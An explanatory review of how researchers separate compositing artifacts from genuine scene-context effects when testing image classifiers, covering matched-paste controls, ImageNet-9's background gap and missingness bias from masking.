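# Compositing artifacts and true context effects in tests of how much image classifiers rely on the scene

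## What changes when an object is pasted into another scene

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this field learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories in its usual version. For every picture, the classifier computes a probability for each category and outputs the most probable one. Experimenters who want broader labels add up the probabilities of related categories. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used eight kinds of object, including dogs, cats, cars and airplanes, and counted a picture as "dog" when the total probability of ImageNet's 118 dog categories was higher than the total for any other kind. Accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly.

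A classifier always returns some category, so it fails by naming the wrong one. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, so it can also miss an object altogether. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, discarding boxes with a confidence below 0.25 and requiring the area a box shared with the true box to exceed half of the area the two covered together.

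A classifier's training label names the object without marking its pixels. Anything in the picture that tends to accompany the label can help predict it, and scenes accompany objects reliably. In COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects, Li found sky in 64% of the pictures with an airplane and 3% of those with a cat. Concrete walls appeared in 5% of the airplane pictures and 45% of the cat pictures. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018) used this regularity to train a network to guess a covered object's category from its surroundings. This works to some extent, though many surroundings fit several objects.

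Ordinary classifiers learn the same regularity without special training. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with synthesised content, a technique called inpainting. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's category 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

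A model's context reliance is the degree to which its answer about an object depends on the surrounding scene. Changing the scene can do harm by removing a helpful cue or adding a misleading one. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples of both. A spectacled bear with its facial marks partly hidden is easier to recognise in its usual surroundings, so removing those surroundings leaves the classifier with less evidence. A cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa has all its features in view, but the snow is evidence for a snow leopard.

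A plain background removes the scene's helpful cues without adding misleading ones, but published results using plain backgrounds don't clearly separate the two effects. Li pasted airplanes onto grey and onto buildings, and accuracy averaged over 20 classifiers was 51 percentage points lower with the building. None of the 64 combinations of object and background reliably beat grey by more than one point, so scenes mostly hindered recognition in those pictures. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on black, white or noise than for the original photographs, which looks like the loss of a helpful cue. But Li compared edited pictures with each other, while Bersch and colleagues compared edited pictures with untouched ones, so some of their 12 to 16 point drop may come from the editing.

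### How a composite is made

To build a composite, an experimenter takes a photograph together with a mask, the map of which pixels belong to the object. The experimenter copies those pixels, resizes them and lays them over a background from another source. At every pixel the arithmetic is a weighted average:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the colour in the photograph that supplied the object, B is the colour in the new background, and α is the mask's value at that pixel, which is 1 inside the object, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. In a colour picture, the sum applies separately to red, green and blue. Li stores all these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a mask value of 128 means roughly one half.

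The formula is correct only if F is the object's pure colour, but in a real photograph, pixels along the object's outline mix its colour with the background's. For example, if a dark horse (brightness 40) stands in front of a bright sky (220), a pixel that covers half of each records 130. Pasting the horse in front of dark trees (50), with the correct α of 0.5 at that pixel, gives 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 50 = 90. A real photograph of the horse in front of those trees would give 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45. The pasted horse therefore has a thin bright rim, even with a perfect mask.

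### The traces that pasting leaves

That rim of old background is a compositing artifact, a trace of cutting and pasting that a camera would not have produced. Zlotnikov and colleagues reduce it by shrinking the mask by one pixel on every side, but this also removes whiskers, antennas and anything else only a pixel or two wide.

A hard seam appears when the mask's opacity, α, jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels. The colours then change abruptly along the whole outline, whereas a lens spreads every edge a little. The standard remedy is to blur the mask so that α falls gradually. In *Making Images Real Again*, a survey of compositing methods, Niu, Cong and colleagues (2021) point out that this smears fine detail and can leave ghosting. Poisson blending, which adjusts the object so that its colour gradients continue smoothly from the new background, lets background colours seep into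 the object and distort it. Either method can therefore change the object that the classifier is being tested on.

Masks are also wrong in places. COCO's outlines are polygons, and a polygon that cuts across the gap between a horse's legs includes part of the old field, while one drawn too tight cuts off an ear. The shape of a mask can even carry information. In one example from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), a network correctly classified patches of a web as "spider web" after inpainting had removed the spider, but when an occlusion mask was laid over the spider-free picture, the network classified the surrounding patches as "garden spider". One picture is weak evidence, but it suggests a mechanism, since a network's features near a mask also encode the mask's unnatural edge.

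A pasted object keeps the lighting and colour of its original scene. An object photographed at noon and pasted into a night street is too bright, and its highlights may be on the wrong side. Zlotnikov and colleagues scale the object's brightness toward that of the background patch beneath it, by at most 15%, but this does not correct the direction of the light. The object's shadow and reflection are usually left behind because the mask covers only the object. *Hybrid Generative-Discriminative Object Placement* (2026) lists missing shadows, inconsistent illumination and irrational placement among the faults of simple cut-and-paste. An object without a shadow often also lacks support, as in Niu and colleagues' example of a suitcase hanging in the air.

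Pasting can also change an object's size and position. An experimenter who wants to vary only the background has a reason to hold both fixed. Li scales every object until its longer side spans 134 pixels and centres it on a 224 by 224 pixel canvas, so a cat and a train appear equally long. Perspective can clash if the object was photographed from above and the background with a level camera. An object pasted on top of the whole scene will also cover a fence that should be in front of it.

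The last group of traces is hard for people to notice. The two photographs may differ in sharpness, because one was out of focus or because resizing softened the object. Each sensor also leaves its own pattern of noise. JPEG compression encodes a picture in small square blocks, and after the object is resized and pasted, its blocks no longer line up with those around it.

### Splitting the drop

A background is congruent if the object usually occurs there and incongruent if it doesn't. How often an object and a background appear together in photographs is a weak guide to congruence. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane pictures, yet in Li's composites a building filling the frame was the worst background for an airplane. The background can be congruent or incongruent, and the picture can be edited or unedited, which gives four kinds of picture.

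| | Congruent background | Incongruent background |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | ordinary photograph | photograph of the object in an unusual place |
| Edited | matched-paste control | test composite |

The matched-paste control is a composite made by the same process as the test image, with a congruent background. ImageNet-9, a benchmark from 2020, has cells of this kind, with new backgrounds drawn either from the object's own class or from a random one. With such a control, the drop from original photograph to test composite splits in two:

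original − incongruent composite = (original − congruent composite) + (congruent composite − incongruent composite)

Each term is an accuracy. The first bracket is the accuracy lost through recomposition, and the second is the gap between the two kinds of scene. Bersch and colleagues warn of a similar loss in their own work, where the difference between originals and composites may include losses from scaling, insertion and leftover artifacts.

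Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 photographs of cows in pastures (the numbers are invented). It labels 82 correctly when the same cows are cut out and pasted into other pastures, and 64 when they are pasted onto beaches. Recomposition accounts for 8 of the 26-image drop, and the change from pasture to beach accounts for the other 18. An experimenter who skipped the pasture composites would attribute all 26 to the beach.

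The recomposition cost is a net figure and can be negative. As a check, Li pasted 800 objects back onto their own surroundings. On the second set of photographs, one classifier, PoolFormer-S24, lost 9 right answers and gained 26, a net improvement of 17. Li excluded classifiers whose total moved by more than 8, which limits the net change but not the number of answers that change in each direction. The check also captures only the effects of blending and one extra round of cropping and resizing, because an object returned to its own place has the right light and size. Pasting an object into a different pasture introduces the other artifacts, but it also removes the particular fence and herd of the original, so the recomposition cost includes a little lost context.

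### When the two costs do not simply add

The equation holds for any three numbers because the middle term cancels. But reading the 18 as how much a beach would hurt the classification of *unedited* cow pictures assumes that artifacts hurt classification equally in both kinds of scene.

The missing number is the classifier's accuracy on real photographs of cows on beaches. If it were 72, the beach would cause 18 more errors with or without editing, and artifacts would cause 8 more in either place. If it were 80, the beach would cause only 10 more errors in unedited photographs, while artifacts would cause 8 more on pasture and 16 more on the beach, so the composites would exaggerate context reliance. If it were 66, the beach would cause 24 more errors in real photographs, and the composites would understate context reliance. Statisticians call the pattern in the last two cases an interaction,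 meaning that the size of one effect depends on the level of the other factor.

Some interaction between artifacts and scene is likely just because accuracy is measured in percentage points. Accuracy is bounded, so the same disturbance changes fewer answers at 90% than near 50%. In log-odds, the logarithm of right answers over wrong ones, the fall from 90% to 82% is 0.68. If artifacts also lowered the log-odds by 0.68 on the beach, the 64% there would correspond to about 78% in unedited photographs. The beach would then lower accuracy by 12 points in unedited photographs, a third less than the 18 points in the composites, even though beaches don't make artifacts any worse.

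There are also more substantive reasons, and they have opposite effects. A fringe or odd lighting weakens the evidence from the object, so the classifier relies more on the scene, which is misleading when the scene is a beach. But Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that artifacts may be especially harmful in highly typical scenes, where a detector has learned a narrow range of lighting, scale and layout. After pasting, the share of objects for which their detectors produced any candidate box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of scenes, by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. If their explanation is right, a matched-paste control overstates the harm pasting does in other scenes. They also found a milder dip among the most compatible scenes in unedited COCO photographs, so pasting can't be the only cause.

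There is some direct evidence that mask edges interact little with the effect of the background. Li took the assignment of backgrounds to objects that was hardest for one group of classifiers, compared it with the average over other assignments, and then rebuilt the pictures with different mask edges. Blurring the mask changed the drop on the hardest assignment from 6.5 to 6.2 points, and trimming a pixel off its edge changed the drop from 6.6 to 6.8. The comparison did not test light or scale, which stayed the same.

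The most direct test would fill the fourth cell with unedited photographs of objects in incongruent scenes, but this is the hardest cell to fill. Such photographs are rare almost by definition. Of the 4,114 COCO training pictures with a cat, the share that also contain sea rounds to zero, and about 1% of the 2,986 airplane pictures, roughly 30, contain snow. The photographs that do exist show different objects at different distances and angles, so comparing them with ordinary photographs no longer holds the object constant. Nobody can photograph the same cow in the same pose at the same moment in a second scene, such as a beach. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in repeated steps, can draw a more convincing beach around the cow, but the picture is still edited.

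### Whether wrong scale is an artifact or a context

Seams and fringes are artifacts separate from the scene, but whether unusual scale, support and light count as artifacts depends on what one means by context. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to cut-and-paste images because they introduce unnatural lighting, boundaries, sizes and positions. In their own computer-rendered rooms, they deliberately violate context by lifting objects into the air and enlarging them two to four times. A floating mug is thus a defect in a cut-and-paste image but the experimental condition in a rendered one. Both usages are reasonable. Objects have usual sizes relative to their neighbours, and a model can learn them.

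It helps a little to ask whether a camera could have produced the image. A camera could not record a rim of sky around a horse in a forest, but it could record a mug in mid-air if someone had just dropped it. Even whether a scene is odd can be disputed. Niu and colleagues note that a car in the water might have got there by accident, and that a car on snowy ground may have snow on it. If a clean car is pasted into the snowy scene, something is wrong with it, but it is hard to say whether the problem is the editing or the context.

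A fault shared by the congruent and incongruent composites counts as an effect of recomposition, while a fault only in the incongruent one counts toward the accuracy gap between scenes. A cow without a shadow looks wrong on both grass and sand. An airplane needs no shadow or ground beneath it in the sky, but it generally needs both in front of a building. In Li's composites, sky and clouds lowered accuracy on airplanes by only 6 and 4 points relative to plain grey, while the other six backgrounds lowered it by 27 to 51. The scene may well account for most of that difference, but some of it could come from the missing runway, and there is no way to separate the two effects with composites made this way.

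## Pasting and masking without a matched control

Several early experiments compared an edited picture only with its original, without a matched-paste control.

### Transplanted objects

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. At several of these places the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also missed a cup and some books that it had found in the original photograph, and changed a label from chair to couch. Some of these errors involved objects that the elephant didn't touch.

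They then picked random pairs of photographs, copied an object's pixels from one photograph to the other without blending, and moved the object across the picture in 10-pixel steps. This gave about a thousand composites for a typical pair, on which they ran five detectors, all trained on COCO. They printed only examples where many new categories appeared, so the examples don't indicate how often detectors fail.

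To estimate a rate, they moved objects across 29 pictures in 5-pixel steps and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after:

score = total overlap of matched boxes / the larger of (boxes before) and (boxes after − 1)

Two boxes can match only if they have the same category. Each overlap lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of all positions, but at only 4.5% of positions where the pasted object's box overlapped no original box. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from occlusion, which can also cause errors in unedited photographs. The 4.5% is harder to explain. The threshold is also lenient, since a detector that loses one of four objects and leaves the other three boxes unmoved still scores 0.75.

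Rosenfeld and colleagues offered several possible explanations. The pasted object hides parts of other objects. Its abrupt edges may look unlike any edge in the training photographs. The training set may contain no elephants near books, so the combination could mislead the detector. Pooling layers, which shrink the network's representation of the picture, make the output sensitive to small shifts. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap a more confident box, so losing one box can bring back another, and the change can spread across the picture.

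They favoured an explanation called feature interference, in which the features a detector computes for one object also depend on pixels elsewhere. Tsotsos described the problem as "everything connected to everything" in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. Their evidence is a photograph of a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". Pixels off the object clearly affected the label in this picture, but random noise doesn't depict a scene, so the "dog" error is hard to attribute to the scene's meaning.

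Unfamiliar pairings can't be the whole explanation either. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which adds no new combination of categories, and errors still appeared. This is close to a matched-paste control, since even the copy's sensor noise is right. But they showed only four pictures and one detector, and gave no error rate to compare with the rate for foreign objects, so the test doesn't show how much unfamiliar pairings add. It also doesn't rule out context as a cause of the errors. In one picture, the detector labeled a cow's foot near a television a "remote", which is a reasonable guess for a small object in that position.

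Position also matters for a newer detector. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes, on street photographs to which a generator had added objects. Misses depended more on where an object stood than on what it was. Even when the object was always a robot, misses clustered in particular parts of the picture. The comparison doesn't rule out that the generator drew worse robots there.

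### Networks trained on objects or backgrounds alone

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, removed parts of pictures instead of adding them. They trained copies of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on three versions of ImageNet. One used the original photographs. Another used only the objects, cropped to the smallest rectangle that held all their labelled boxes, with any space between boxes blacked out. The last used only the backgrounds, with every labelled box blacked out. They then tested each network on all three versions, with these results (percent correct among 1,000 categories):

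| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 58.2 | 50.7 | 3.8 |
| Objects | 33.4 | 60.8 | 1.4 |
| Backgrounds | 4.3 | 1.7 | 14.4 |

The background network's 14.4% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With the categories merged into 127 broader ones, AlexNet scored 41.7% on backgrounds, while volunteers scored 18.4%. The volunteers did better on objects, scoring 81.3% against AlexNet's 75.3%.

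But the background network's accuracy measures only what a network *can* learn from surroundings, and the first row of the table doesn't establish how much an ordinary classifier relies on them. The ordinary network scored only 3.8% on backgrounds. It may have learned little about scenes, or a good deal that the black boxes prevented it from using. Its loss of 7.5 points on objects is also ambiguous. The crops contained enough information for another network to reach 60.8%, so the loss must come from what the ordinary network had learned. It could have learned to use the surroundings, or just to expect objects at their usual size in an uncropped photograph.

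In *Noise or Signal*, which introduced ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) objected that large black rectangles add their own biases. A rectangle reveals the object's size and rough proportions, which differ between categories. They trained a network on cut-out objects on a black background and tested it on pictures with the objects removed. Its accuracy was about 23% across nine categories, compared with 11% for guessing. They attributed the excess to the visible size of the missing boxes, although scraps of background left around the cut-out training objects could also have contributed.

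Changing the colour of the patch doesn't remove this problem. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) covered objects with white and tested 32 networks, but a white patch also shows where something is missing. A closely fitted mask can show the object's shape as well. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), which tests networks that tell individual jaguars apart, blacked out the animal and left a jaguar-shaped hole. When a generator filled the hole with plausible scenery, the measured reliance on background was lower for most networks. Evidently, some of what looked like background information had come from the outline.

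Some of AlexNet's 14.4% may therefore come from the boxes. But Zhu and colleagues found units in the background network that responded to outdoor scenery shared by jetties, viaducts and space shuttles, so the network had also learned something about scenes.

### Why a blank background is not neutral

No pixel value means "nothing here". Black, for example, is common in photographs of night skies and crossword puzzles. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels, so an experimenter who removes a region has to fill it with something. A vision transformer instead divides the picture into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. An experimenter can delete some tokens and run the network on the rest.

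Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used this difference to test whether blacking out is a fair way to remove information. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking them out for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and deleting the tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, though removing unimportant patches would change few answers if black were neutral. With half of each picture blacked out at random, its answers were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S kept far more of its answers, and those that changed usually moved to a related category.

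This comparison changes both the network type and the removal method, so they also tried black patches on ViT-S. The bias was still much smaller than for ResNet-50, though larger than with deleted tokens. For ResNet-50, replacing black with the average ImageNet colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but a blurred region still contains information about what was there.

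The size of the effect may not carry over to object-only pictures, because scattered black squares look more like a crossword than an object on a uniform background does, and the bias was weaker with very large patches. Their test on COCO is closer to the object-only case. They removed the people from 21,634 pictures and checked the labels for everything else. ResNet-50's labels changed more than the transformer's. Some of those changes could be real context effects, since the presence of a person makes a tennis racket more likely.

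Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half their patches blacked out largely removed the bias, but the retrained network may use context differently from the original.

Transformers can also fail badly when the black patches stay in the picture. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then answered "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking:

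bias = Σ q ln(q / p)

Here p is the share of clean pictures that receive a given answer, q is the share of masked pictures that receive it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose a model calls 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked scans healthy. The bias is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the shares had stayed the same, so errors that cancel out across categories don't affect it.

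Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a simple linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted to make the answer for a masked picture match the answer for the clean one. This is useful for explaining predictions but risky in a test of context reliance, because if the mask covers the scene, restoring the original answers can also hide the real effect of losing the scene.

A blank background can itself act as a scene. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested this with image retrieval, where a network converts an object into a list of numbers and a search returns the object with the most similar list. The search covered about 845,000 objects in unedited pictures, and a result was correct if its category matched. They filled everything outside the object with grey and averaged the network's features over the object's area only. Ten networks kept between 28%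 and 67% of the accuracy they had with full pictures. The most accurate network on full pictures fell from 88.2% to 59.3%. On average, the networks kept 80% of their accuracy for the largest third of objects and 20% for the smallest third.

When retrieval failed, the object's features had moved toward those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. About a third of the changed matches were kites, which usually appear against the sky. The convolutional network in the group kept 66% of its accuracy, slightly more than a comparable transformer's 59%, so transformers have no special advantage when grey pixels stay in the picture.

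Meivar and Avidan also tested whether the cut edge or the artificial fill caused the drop in accuracy. Softening the edge raised the share of accuracy kept by only about one point. Replacing grey with a blurred version of the real background raised it by 9 to 12 points for two networks, but the gain vanished when they shuffled the background's pixels, which kept the colours and destroyed the layout. The blur probably helped because it left some of the scene visible. Pasting objects into random real scenes lowered accuracy for all ten networks, and for eight of them by at least as much as grey did. Grey is therefore not uniquely harmful, though without a matched-paste control the drop for real scenes includes the accuracy lost to pasting itself.

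In other experiments grey may make an object *easier* to recognise. Airplanes, like kites, often appear against a plain sky, so some of Li's 51-point gap between grey and buildings could come from the grey helping recognition. Cars rarely appear against sky alone, and the eight backgrounds lowered their accuracy by 9 to 21 points. This problem doesn't affect Li's choice of the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, because every object appears exactly once in each assignment, so Li subtracts the same grey accuracies from every total.

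The effect also depends on the kind of model. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a classifier that picks the label that lets a diffusion model reconstruct the picture best. Removing the background lowered its accuracy from 91.4% to 81.3%, while a conventional baseline scored 97.1% without the background, about the same as on unaltered pictures. The diffusion classifier adds up reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object.

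Similar results across several plain fills are only weak evidence that the fills don't bias the classifier. Bersch and colleagues got similar accuracies with black, white and noise fills, but in Jain and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 also behaved similarly under several fills and was badly biased under all of them.

This ambiguity hardly matters for a claim about robustness, since the models got the elephant and the tumour wrong even though both were in plain view. A claim about context reliance needs more evidence, because a misleading scene, a hard edge and a grey area that resembles sky can all produce the same drop in performance relative to the original photograph.

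## Pasting into scenes of the same class as a control

ImageNet-9 reduces the ambiguity between compositing artifacts and true context effects by pasting each object onto a background from its own class, as a control, and onto one from a random class.

### Building ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues sorted 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into nine classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They grouped categories that share an ancestor in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The number of categories in each class varies, with 116 under "dog" and 16 under "fish". The classes are broad because too few ImageNet pictures have a box around the object to support the usual categories. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures.

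They used only pictures with exactly one labelled box. To turn the box into a mask, they ran GrabCut, a 2004 algorithm that starts from a rectangle and repeatedly re-estimates which pixels belong to the object, mainly from their colours. They dropped pictures on which GrabCut failed. For the test set, they also checked the masks by hand and removed those that missed the object or kept a significant part of the background.

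Each background still had its old object in it. To cover the object, the researchers took the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside its bounding box, tiled the whole picture with that strip, and copied the tiled pattern into the box. They chose not to use learned inpainting. They skipped pictures whose box filled more than 90% of the frame, and removed test backgrounds that still showed a member of the class, such as a second dog without a box.

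This gave the original pictures and seven altered versions:

| Version | Object | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | unchanged | unchanged |
| ONLY-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| ONLY-BG-T | tiled background | unchanged |
| NO-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| ONLY-FG | unchanged | black |
| MIXED-SAME | unchanged | from a random picture of the same class |
| MIXED-RAND | unchanged | from a random picture of a random class |
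| MIXED-NEXT | unchanged | from a random picture of the next class in a fixed order |

The MIXED versions take their backgrounds from ONLY-BG-T, so a composite can contain a visible patch where a strip of background repeats, as well as a cut edge around the object.

Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons for comparing MIXED-RAND with MIXED-SAME as well as with ORIGINAL. GrabCut leaves rough edges, and small traces of the old background stay attached to the object. Both faults occur in both versions, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should remove most of their effect. The result is the background gap, or BG-gap:

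BG-gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND

### Equal drops that split differently

Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on all of ImageNet and networks trained on IN-9L, which contains all the ImageNet pictures in the 370 categories, with or without bounding boxes. IN-9L is about four times as large as ImageNet-9's training set. The two groups of networks share two architectures, ResNet-50 and a wider variant of it. The accuracies (in percent) and gaps (in percentage points) below are from Xiao and colleagues, and the accuracy lost to recomposition is calculated from their figures as ORIGINAL minus MIXED-SAME.

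| Network | Training pictures | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | Recomposition cost | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet | ImageNet | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Wide ResNet | IN-9L | 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 6.6 | 12.6 |

The two ResNet-50s lose 19.9 and 20.7 points from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND. Without MIXED-SAME, an experimenter would conclude that they depend on the scene about equally. But most of the ImageNet network's loss occurs between ORIGINAL and MIXED-SAME, before the class of the scene changes, while most of the IN-9L network's loss occurs between MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND, when the class does change.

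The size of the reversal depends on whether the losses are measured in log-odds or percentage points. In log-odds, the ImageNet network loses 1.69 through recomposition and 0.37 through the change of scene, while the IN-9L network loses 1.07 and 1.06. The IN-9L network's loss is therefore split almost evenly in log-odds, but in percentage points it comes mostly from the change of scene. On both scales, the IN-9L network loses less than the ImageNet network through recomposition and more through the change of scene.

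The other networks fit the same pattern. For the five networks trained on ImageNet, recomposition lowers accuracy by 11.4 to 21.3 points, and the BG-gap is 6.0 to 13.6 points. For the five trained on IN-9L, recomposition lowers accuracy by 6.4 to 10.5 points, and the BG-gap is 12.6 to 22.0 points.

It isn't clear why training on all of ImageNet makes the gap smaller. One possible explanation is that a network has to rely on the object to tell similar categories apart, because categories such as terriers and spaniels appear against the same backgrounds. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures with between 9 and 144 labels. The gap with 144 labels was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points less than with nine. They also varied the number of training pictures from a quarter of the number in ImageNet-9 to four times that number, and the gap hardly changed. Training networks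 to resist tiny adversarial changes to the pixels didn't reduce it either.

The ImageNet-trained network's larger drop in accuracy after recomposition (13.9 against 6.4) may be partly due to its longer list of possible answers rather than a greater sensitivity to seams. A network trained on IN-9L has to choose one of nine classes, while a network trained on ImageNet can also choose one of 630 categories outside all nine. If a rough edge changes the answer more or less at random, the new answer is less likely to fall in the right class when there are 1,000 possible answers.

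Xiao and colleagues did not use their same-class control, MIXED-SAME, for every claim. They reported that a network trained on ImageNet-9's own training pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of test pictures correctly, counting those it got right on ORIGINAL and wrong on MIXED-RAND. But the same network scored 86.0% on ORIGINAL, 73.8% on MIXED-SAME and 53.6% on MIXED-RAND, so it lost about 12 of the 32 points even with a same-class background. The network probably got some of the 35% wrong because of the pasting, so the share for which it needs the right kind of scene is likely smaller.

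### What each difference still mixes together

Here too, some of the accuracy lost to recomposition comes from lost context, because a same-class background can differ sharply from the object's own scene. ImageNet-9's reptile class includes the loggerhead, a sea turtle, and the sidewinder, a desert rattlesnake, so a MIXED-SAME composite can show a sea turtle on sand dunes.

Another result suggests that replacing a background with one from the same class causes only a modest loss of information about which of the nine classes the image belongs to. A network trained only on tiled backgrounds, which had learned to identify the class from the scenery, scored 49.1% on ORIGINAL and 45.8% on MIXED-SAME. The comparison doesn't measure the loss of finer cues, such as the particular branch a bird was gripping.

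Coarse classes also hide some errors. If a classifier trained on ImageNet labels the turtle on the dunes "sidewinder", the scene has caused an error, but the label counts as correct because both animals are reptiles. With the original 1,000 categories, accuracy on MIXED-SAME would be lower and the drop in accuracy from recomposition would be larger.

The BG-gap combines the effect of losing a helpful cue with the effect of gaining a misleading one. A network could have a gap of 14 points mostly because suitable backgrounds help it classify doubtful cases, or mostly because unsuitable backgrounds make it misclassify easy ones. ONLY-FG can't serve as a neutral baseline for separating these effects, because black surroundings have effects of their own, although the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 84.1% on it, between its scores on MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND.

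The random backgrounds are also chosen independently of the object's class, so about one in nine comes from that same class, which slightly reduces the gap. Removing those cases by arithmetic raises the IN-9L network's gap from 14.3 to about 16.1 points. On MIXED-NEXT, where the background always comes from a different class, the same network scored 71.2%, which is 18.7 points below its score on MIXED-SAME. The remaining difference between the two gaps may come from the particular classes that follow each other in the fixed order.

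The subtraction removes the effect of compositing artifacts only if they do equal harm in both versions, and there are reasons to doubt this. The visibility of a fringe depends on the new background. A fish cut from blue water keeps a thin blue rim, which is nearly invisible against the water in another fish's photograph but obvious against a street. Camera distance can also clash with the new background. Insect photographs are often close-ups with blurred surroundings, so a beetle pasted behind another insect's leaf may look normal, while a beetle of the same size on a road looks enormous. These faults are worse on MIXED-RAND and so widen the BG-gap.

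The old fringe can also narrow the gap, because its colours come from a scene that suits the object and, on MIXED-RAND, it may be the only suitable scenery in the picture. Neither MIXED version can measure the interaction between artifacts and scene described earlier, because both contain artifacts.

### Information that leaks from masks and backgrounds

The tiled patch in a donor background might reveal the class of the removed object, because the patch's size depends on the object's bounding box and objects of different classes tend to fill different shares of the frame. This clue would indicate the right class on MIXED-SAME and usually a wrong one on MIXED-RAND, which would widen the BG-gap even if the classifier ignored the scenery.

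The leakage tests by Xiao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The network trained on cut-out objects against black saw little scenery in training and scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed. A network trained on MIXED-RAND, where the background is unrelated to the label, scored about 15%, not far above chance. The network trained on tiled backgrounds scored 50% on the tiled test pictures. Scenery therefore seems to carry much more information than box size does.

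They suggested that object size is harder to learn from MIXED-RAND pictures than from objects on black. The tiling result casts some doubt on box size as the explanation for the 23%. Tiling replaces the black rectangle with a pattern that is much harder to pick out, yet the accuracy of the network trained on cut-out objects fell only from 23.6% to 22.6%. This makes the other possible source, scraps of old background, somewhat more plausible, since nobody checked GrabCut's training masks by hand.

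An object's exact outline carries more information about its class than a rectangle does. On NO-FG, where a black silhouette replaces the object, the two networks scored 27.9% and 26.7%. These silhouettes don't directly affect the BG-gap, because the MIXED backgrounds contain none.

### Searching for the worst background

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the backgrounds that cause the most misclassifications. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. With the most effective insect background, a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L classified 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and 66.6% of non-insect objects were misclassified on at least one insect background. Most insect backgrounds caused this error far less often.

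The 87.5% is the share of objects that the network misclassified on at least one of many backgrounds. The IN-9L network misclassified 24.4% of MIXED-RAND pictures. If the search ran over the test set, each object could be paired with up to 3,600 backgrounds from the other eight classes. If those attempts were independent, a 1-in-1,700 chance of failure per background would be enough for 87.5% of objects to fail at least once. The attempts aren't really independent, since some backgrounds cause errors with many objects, but the calculation shows that the share can reach 87.5% even if an individual background has little effect.

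A search like this can select for artifacts as well as for misleading scenes. Each composite combines the influence of the scenery with that of any seam, fringe or lighting mismatch between the object and the background. The search keeps the composite with the largest combined effect, which will often be one with bad artifacts too. Counting a failure only when the wrong answer matches the background's class offers some protection. A seam that changed answers at random would meet that condition only about one time in eight, but over thousands of attempts that could still happen many times.

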